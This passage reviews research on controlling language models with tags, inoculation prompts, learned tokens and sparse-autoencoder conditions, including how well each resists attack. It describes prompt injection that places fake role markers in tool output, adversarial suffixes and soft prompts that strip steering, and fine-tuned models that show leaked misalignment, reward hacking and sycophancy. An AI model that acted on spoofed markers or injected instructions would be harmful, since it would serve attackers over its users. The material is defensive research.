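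When prompts did not ask for the unwanted trait, the models showed less of it than with ordinary inoculation in all six set-ups, and on average they kept more of the wanted trait. Repeating the clean examples with the instruction on all of them helped less, so the varied prompts contributed to the improvement. The approach resembles mixing untagged text into pretraining, since both train the model on some examples without the tag.

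Sorting an example with the unwanted trait into the clean set makes the trait leak much more, while giving a clean example the inoculation instruction does little damage. A developer should therefore treat an example as clean only when fairly sure that it is. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that even a clean set of 1% reduced leakage when repeated often enough.

With this method, anyone can still get the trait by asking for it directly. Dymkiewicz and colleagues also tied the trait to a password in the instruction, so the model showed it much less when given a wrong password. A developer could then remove the password from users' requests before they reach the model.

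Gautam and Shah (2026), in *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting*, instead add a stage of consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer with and without a cue. They report that this reduces the misalignment that remains after inoculation and takes little compute.

### New tokens instead of instructions

Users are less likely to trigger a new token by accident because it has no ordinary meaning, but for the same reason it cannot signal that a trait is expected. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) therefore gave its token a meaning before fine-tuning. The researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of artificial documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. The documents describe a "quarantine" mode in which AI systems may misbehave for research,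 while behaving normally elsewhere. They then fine-tuned the model on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with a system prompt that placed it in this mode.

Without the token in the prompt, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same system prompts but no quarantine documents. On six tests of broader misalignment, the average rates were 17% and 41%, so the documents were essential. But inoculation prompting suppressed risky advice better, and the results did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Prompts similar to those in the fine-tuning data also brought back misaligned behaviour, even without the token.

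*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses a learned label whose internal state no typed text can reproduce. Castillo and colleagues pursue a related aim by giving the control signal its own input, separate from the text. On reward hacking, the learned label had the lowest leakage of the inoculation methods tested, and no typed prompt brought back much of the behaviour. The method failed on two other tasks. In one, the models agreed with users' wrong answers more often than models trained with a rival inoculation method did. In the other, the label was itself an instruction to be mean, and typing it made most of the models harass people.

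## Contrary context, false tags and unseen combinations, 2024 to 2026

A tag makes some continuations more likely but does not rule out any. Contrary text can outweigh it even in a model that has learned its training data perfectly. Suppose a classifier tagged texts as good or bad, both kinds were equally common, and 1% of the tags were wrong. A text with the good tag is then 99 times as likely to be good as bad. If every sentence of a prompt is three times as likely in bad text, the odds that the text is good are 99 to 81 after four sentences and 99 to 243 after five. If the language model is viewed as a mixture of good and bad text, its weight on good text drops from 99% to 55% and then to 29%.

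An ideal model would not discount tags that are never wrong in this way, but a real model has had little practice at following a tag that conflicts with the text.

### Sparse autoencoder features as conditions

In November 2026, Castillo and colleagues presented a model trained on text that often contradicts its own context. They took the model's controls from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a language model's internal state into simpler parts, so that a large set would be available from the start.

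At each token, this state is a list of numbers, most of which mean little individually. The autoencoder turns the list into a much longer one with few non-zero entries, then rebuilds the original:

z = σ(x·W₁ + b₁)

x̂ = z·W₂ + b₂

Here x is the internal state, z is the long list, x̂ is the reconstruction, and σ sets values below a threshold to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the vectors b so that x̂ stays close to x while z has few non-zero entries. Each entry of z is called a feature, and many of them each respond to a single recognisable subject, such as loans and mortgages. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes features as detectors without known labels and cautions that they may not cover everything the model represents.

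Castillo and colleagues prepared their training data in three steps:

1. They cut 53.8 billion tokens of educational web text into segments of 128 tokens and ran each segment through Google's Gemma 3 and an autoencoder with 65,536 features.
2. They dropped features that were unclear, very rare or very common, which left 16,261. They then grouped similar features and kept the 844 groups that best covered the text.
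3. For each segment, they listed up to 48 strongly active groups as wanted conditions and up to 48 others as unwanted ones, usually groups that were inactive.

The lists go into an encoder, a separate network with as many layers as the decoder that generates the text. Every decoder layer can use the encoder's output, but no connection runs the other way, so even a long text can't alter the representation of the conditions. The text can still outweigh the conditions, because the decoder uses both to predict the next token.

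To make the decoder rely on the conditions, Castillo and colleagues cut the documents at 15% of the segment boundaries and shuffled the continuations. A page about tides might then continue as a page about taxes, a change the decoder could predict only from the conditions. In an experiment with smaller models, this shuffling made steering 12% stronger but did not clearly improve resistance to hostile prompts.

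By default, the finished model predicts the conditions for the next segment from the text so far. A user can replace them with the conditions for a concept, which a program works out from 144 examples or a one-sentence description. Reversing these conditions suppressed the concept, but requesting its absence in the description strengthened it.

### Steering under attack

The main model, Mancelle-3B, has 3 billion parameters and was trained on about 500 billion tokens, or nearly ten passes over its data. Castillo and colleagues compared it with three open models of similar size, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and SmolLM3. They also trained two versions of Pythia on the same steered conversations used to fine-tune Mancelle. One version received the concept as a written instruction, and the other received a list of attributes and levels, as in SteerLM.

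GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, rated how clearly each reply expressed the requested concept, from 0 to 2. The attacks then added a suffix to the question to remove the concept from the reply while keeping the reply fluent. In the "rewriting" attack, a language model proposed up to eight suffixes per concept. In the "trained attacker" attack, a small model learned through reinforcement learning to write suffixes. The "soft prompt" attack optimised four vectors instead of choosing words, which requires access to the model's parameters.

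| Model and form of control | Score before attack | Score kept after rewriting | Concepts broken by trained attacker | Score kept after soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, separate encoder | 1.33 | 92% | 2 of 37 | 81% |
| Pythia trained with instructions | 1.66 | 85% | 21 of 47 | 33% |
| Pythia trained with attribute lists | 1.26 | 73% | 11 of 33 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5, instruction only | 1.24 | 26% | 37 of 39 | 45% |
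| SmolLM3, instruction only | 1.22 | 19% | 36 of 38 | 34% |

The fourth column counts only concepts that the method had expressed clearly and fluently before the attack. A concept counted as broken if its score fell by at least 0.5 while fluency fell by no more than 0.5.

Training on steered conversations explains part of the robustness, since both trained Pythia models resisted rewritten suffixes far better than Qwen2.5 and SmolLM3 did. The Pythia model trained with instructions ended that attack with a higher score than Mancelle, 1.41 compared with 1.23. Mancelle scored higher only under the two stronger attacks.

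Pythia's pretraining also differed from Mancelle's, so Castillo and colleagues ran a closer comparison with models of about 400 million parameters trained on the same documents. After the attacks, the small Mancelle scored between 1.25 and 1.50, while the ordinary model scored no higher than 0.83 with any method. But the ordinary model had started much lower and kept about the same share of its original score.

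The separate encoder offers less protection against someone who can change the model's internal state. When the soft prompt could also set vectors that Mancelle adds in 14 of its layers, only 28% of the score remained. Subtracting a concept's direction from the internal state removed up to 39% of the score, in the middle of the range for the other methods, without much loss of fluency. Anyone who downloads the model can make these changes, but users of a hosted service normally can't.

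### The cost of the separate encoder

On a set of general tests where guessing scores 0, Mancelle-3B averaged 0.317 and Pythia 0.338. Castillo and colleagues attribute this gap to the repeated training data. Results from the smaller models suggest that the design also lowers scores. The 412-million-parameter Mancelle scored 0.154, compared with 0.221 for an ordinary model of about the same size and 0.213 for an ordinary model with only 286 million parameters.

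Labelling took 5% to 10% of the computing budget. The share was this low because the model used each label nearly ten times. If the model had seen each text only once, labelling would have required about half as much computing as pretraining. The labelled data take up 2.7 terabytes compressed.

### Who can write a tag

Anyone can type a plain-text tag, so users could invent web addresses for sites that never existed. A web page or an email that a model reads can contain the same tag. The model receives only a sequence of tokens, so it cannot check who wrote the tag. A developer can delete such tags from outside text, but ordinary sentences in the style of the tagged source may have a similar effect.

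Reserved tokens offer some protection against false tags, because the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can break a typed copy of a reserved token into several ordinary tokens. Only the developer's software can then insert the real one. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on the markers that tag the author of each passage in a chat by showing where each speaker's turn begins. They placed false markers in the output of a tool, such as a search program, to make an attacker's text look like an instruction.

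Splitting the false markers into ordinary tokens lowered the attack's success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points in three of four model families. For Qwen3-8B, the rate fell by only 8 points, because the model still recognised the false turn from its wording when it reasoned before answering. The protection also depends on software settings. Zhan and colleagues found 67 different tokenizer configurations among the 400 most downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. In 33 of them, the standard option for splitting false markers did not split those used around tool output.

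Even a genuine marker does not always determine how a model treats a passage. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) marked an entire conversation, including the model's own reasoning and answers, as the user's words. Probes of the model's internal state still matched each passage to the speaker whose style it resembled.

This happens because several cues usually occur together in ordinary training data. User messages have a typical style and layout as well as the right marker, so a model can identify the speaker without relying on the marker. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, found that all the models they tested used unreliable style or layout cues. When they trained a small artificial model to ignore misleading style, it became more vulnerable to misleading layout. They had better results with a separate detector that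 compares the speaker the model seems to infer with the true one.

Another option is to mark every token rather than only the start of a passage. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) compares reserved tokens with vectors that the software adds to each token according to that token's level of authority. The paper's own method also adds the signal inside the network. Outside text can't reproduce such vectors, but the model must still learn to give them enough weight.

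A typed tag can't enter Castillo and colleagues' encoder directly, but a hostile text could still influence the conditions when the model predicts them from the text. Castillo and colleagues expect this to require access to the model's parameters. Their attacks don't show whether that expectation is right, because they ran at full steering strength, where the requested concept alone determines the conditions for the reply.

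### Traits that come with a tag

A genuine tag that the model follows can still change more than the user wanted. Suppose that positive and negative reviews are equally common in the training data, and that 80% of the positive ones and 50% of the negative ones are formal. If the model has learned the tag correctly, a request for a positive review raises the chance of formal language from 65% to 80%, because the two traits are linked in the data.

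Steering inside a trained model has similar side effects. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) used sparse autoencoder features to make text more positive in models that generate by gradually refining a whole passage. In one model, steering with 50 features per direction also raised a classifier's confidence that the text was formal from 57.7% to 94.5%. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) found that changing the same feature can push the output in different directions depending on the context. The best predictors of side effects also varied across the four models tested.

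A requested topic can also make an answer less accurate. When Castillo and colleagues asked Mancelle why Kobe beef is expensive and steered it towards loans and mortgages, the model described the beef as "high-risk, high-frequency trading assets". To discourage such errors, the researchers had used a language model to compare steered replies in the fine-tuning data with ordinary ones, and had removed the 14.6% of checkable replies that gave a different answer.

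### Combinations absent from training

Training data rarely contain every combination of traits that users might want. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation*, tested what happens when some are missing. They used four collections of reviews with between 8 and 40 combinations of attributes such as sentiment, tense and type of cuisine. Every single attribute occurred in training, but the researchers withheld some combinations in three ways:

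- One missing: training covers all combinations except one, and the test repeats this for each combination in turn.
- Half missing: the withheld half is chosen to make its pairs of attributes as different as possible from those in training.
- Most missing: training covers as few combinations as possible.

The table gives the average share of attributes that classifiers found in the output, first for combinations seen in training and then for unseen ones.

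| Method | One missing | Half missing | Most missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL-style control codes | 78.9% → 75.1% | 77.8% → 70.0% | 77.9% → 65.9% |
| Contrastive Prefix (learned vectors before the text) | 83.8% → 80.4% | 81.2% → 69.8% | 79.9% → 57.6% |
| Distribution Lens (attributes learned separately) | 84.8% → 55.6% | 85.5% → 49.5% | 87.8% → 51.5% |
| PPLM | 41.1% → 40.6% | 42.3% → 39.6% | 43.1% → 40.2% |
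| ChatGPT with five examples | 56.6% → 49.2% | 57.1% → 49.8% | 56.6% → 49.5% |

Control codes held up well compared with most newer methods, and they had the best score on unseen combinations when training covered few combinations. PPLM lost less control, but it had little to begin with. The drop also depended on which combinations were withheld. When Zhong and colleagues withheld a random half of the combinations in one collection, control codes showed almost no drop. With the more demanding split, the codes' accuracy on that collection was 5.65% lower for unseen combinations than for seen ones.

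These averages overstate how often a text gets every attribute right. On restaurant reviews with four attributes, the control codes averaged 68.3% accuracy per attribute when one combination was missing. If errors were independent, all four attributes would be right in about 22% of texts (0.683⁴). Random output would average about 42.5% per attribute, because some attributes have only two possible values.

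Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model treats a new combination of attributes like a similar one from training. If it has seen positive sports texts only in the past tense, it may ignore a request for the present tense. To counter this, their training method, Meta-MCTG, updates a temporary copy of the model on one batch, tests the copy on training examples that combine the same attributes differently, and uses both losses to adjust the real model. This raised accuracy on unseen combinations in 17 of 18 comparisons, but by at most 3.64 points. The method can't be used when most combinations are missing from the training data, because there are no suitable examples to test the copy on.

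In an earlier test, *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation* (2022) withheld the length label from all texts on one topic, then asked for texts of a given length on that topic. A model that read the request as a text prefix handled this with little difficulty, but FUDGE, which uses a classifier to adjust each next-token prediction, lost much of its accuracy and wrote poor text.

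Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, returned to the restaurant reviews with a model steered by an internal code, a short list of numbers for each attribute. One way to find a code is to adjust the numbers until the model's built-in classifiers detect every requested attribute. Text generated from codes found this way matched the request only about as often as chance. These codes were three to seven times further from the training codes than working codes were, so the text generator could not use them properly.

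Bing and Shao did better by predicting the average code for the requested attributes. On an unseen combination, accuracy ranged from 55.2% for the smallest model to 76.1% for one with a billion parameters. With the version of GPT-2 that Zhong and colleagues used, it was 61.5%, below the 68.3% for control codes, although the 68.3% is an average over all 40 possible missing combinations.

Plain instructions also interfere with each other. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, asked three models for text at five levels of a trait and measured how well the requested order matched a judge's ranking. In stories, adding a level of persuasiveness to the prompt lowered the correlation for humour from 0.81 to 0.36 for an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, but only from 0.92 to 0.90 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. *Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules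 for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation* (2026) similarly found that models fine-tuned to control sentiment and topic together did worse on either than the best single-attribute models.

Published control rates may be too high. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, retested 12 systems, including CTRL, PPLM, GeDi and DExperts, on the same data. They averaged the results of three classifiers for sentiment and for topic because a single classifier can favour some systems. Most of the results that could be compared with earlier ones were worse.

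### Average rates and the worst case

A developer who wants to enforce a rule needs more than a low average failure rate. Suppose that a tag reduces unwanted output to 0.1% of replies and that failures are independent. The chance of at least one failure in n replies is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If each reply has a 0.1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 9.5% in 100 replies, 63% in 1,000 and over 99.99% in 10,000. A service that produces a million replies a day would have about 1,000 daily failures. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 random tests without a failure.

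Failures are also unlikely to be independent. An average of 0.1% could mean that every prompt fails once in a thousand attempts, or that one prompt in a thousand fails every time. In the second case, someone who finds a bad prompt can reuse it, and the average no longer describes their results. Korbak and colleagues were still finding worse prompts when they stopped red-teaming after ten rounds. Mancelle's result of 2 broken concepts out of 37 comes from one attacker after 40 training steps, and a stronger attacker might break more.

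A tag can't provide such a limit, because a language model normally gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero. A program outside the model can set a banned token's probability to zero, much as TiMoE gives no weight to experts trained on later text. This works for a fixed list of words or a required format, but not for insults or false statements, which people can express in countless combinations of ordinary words.
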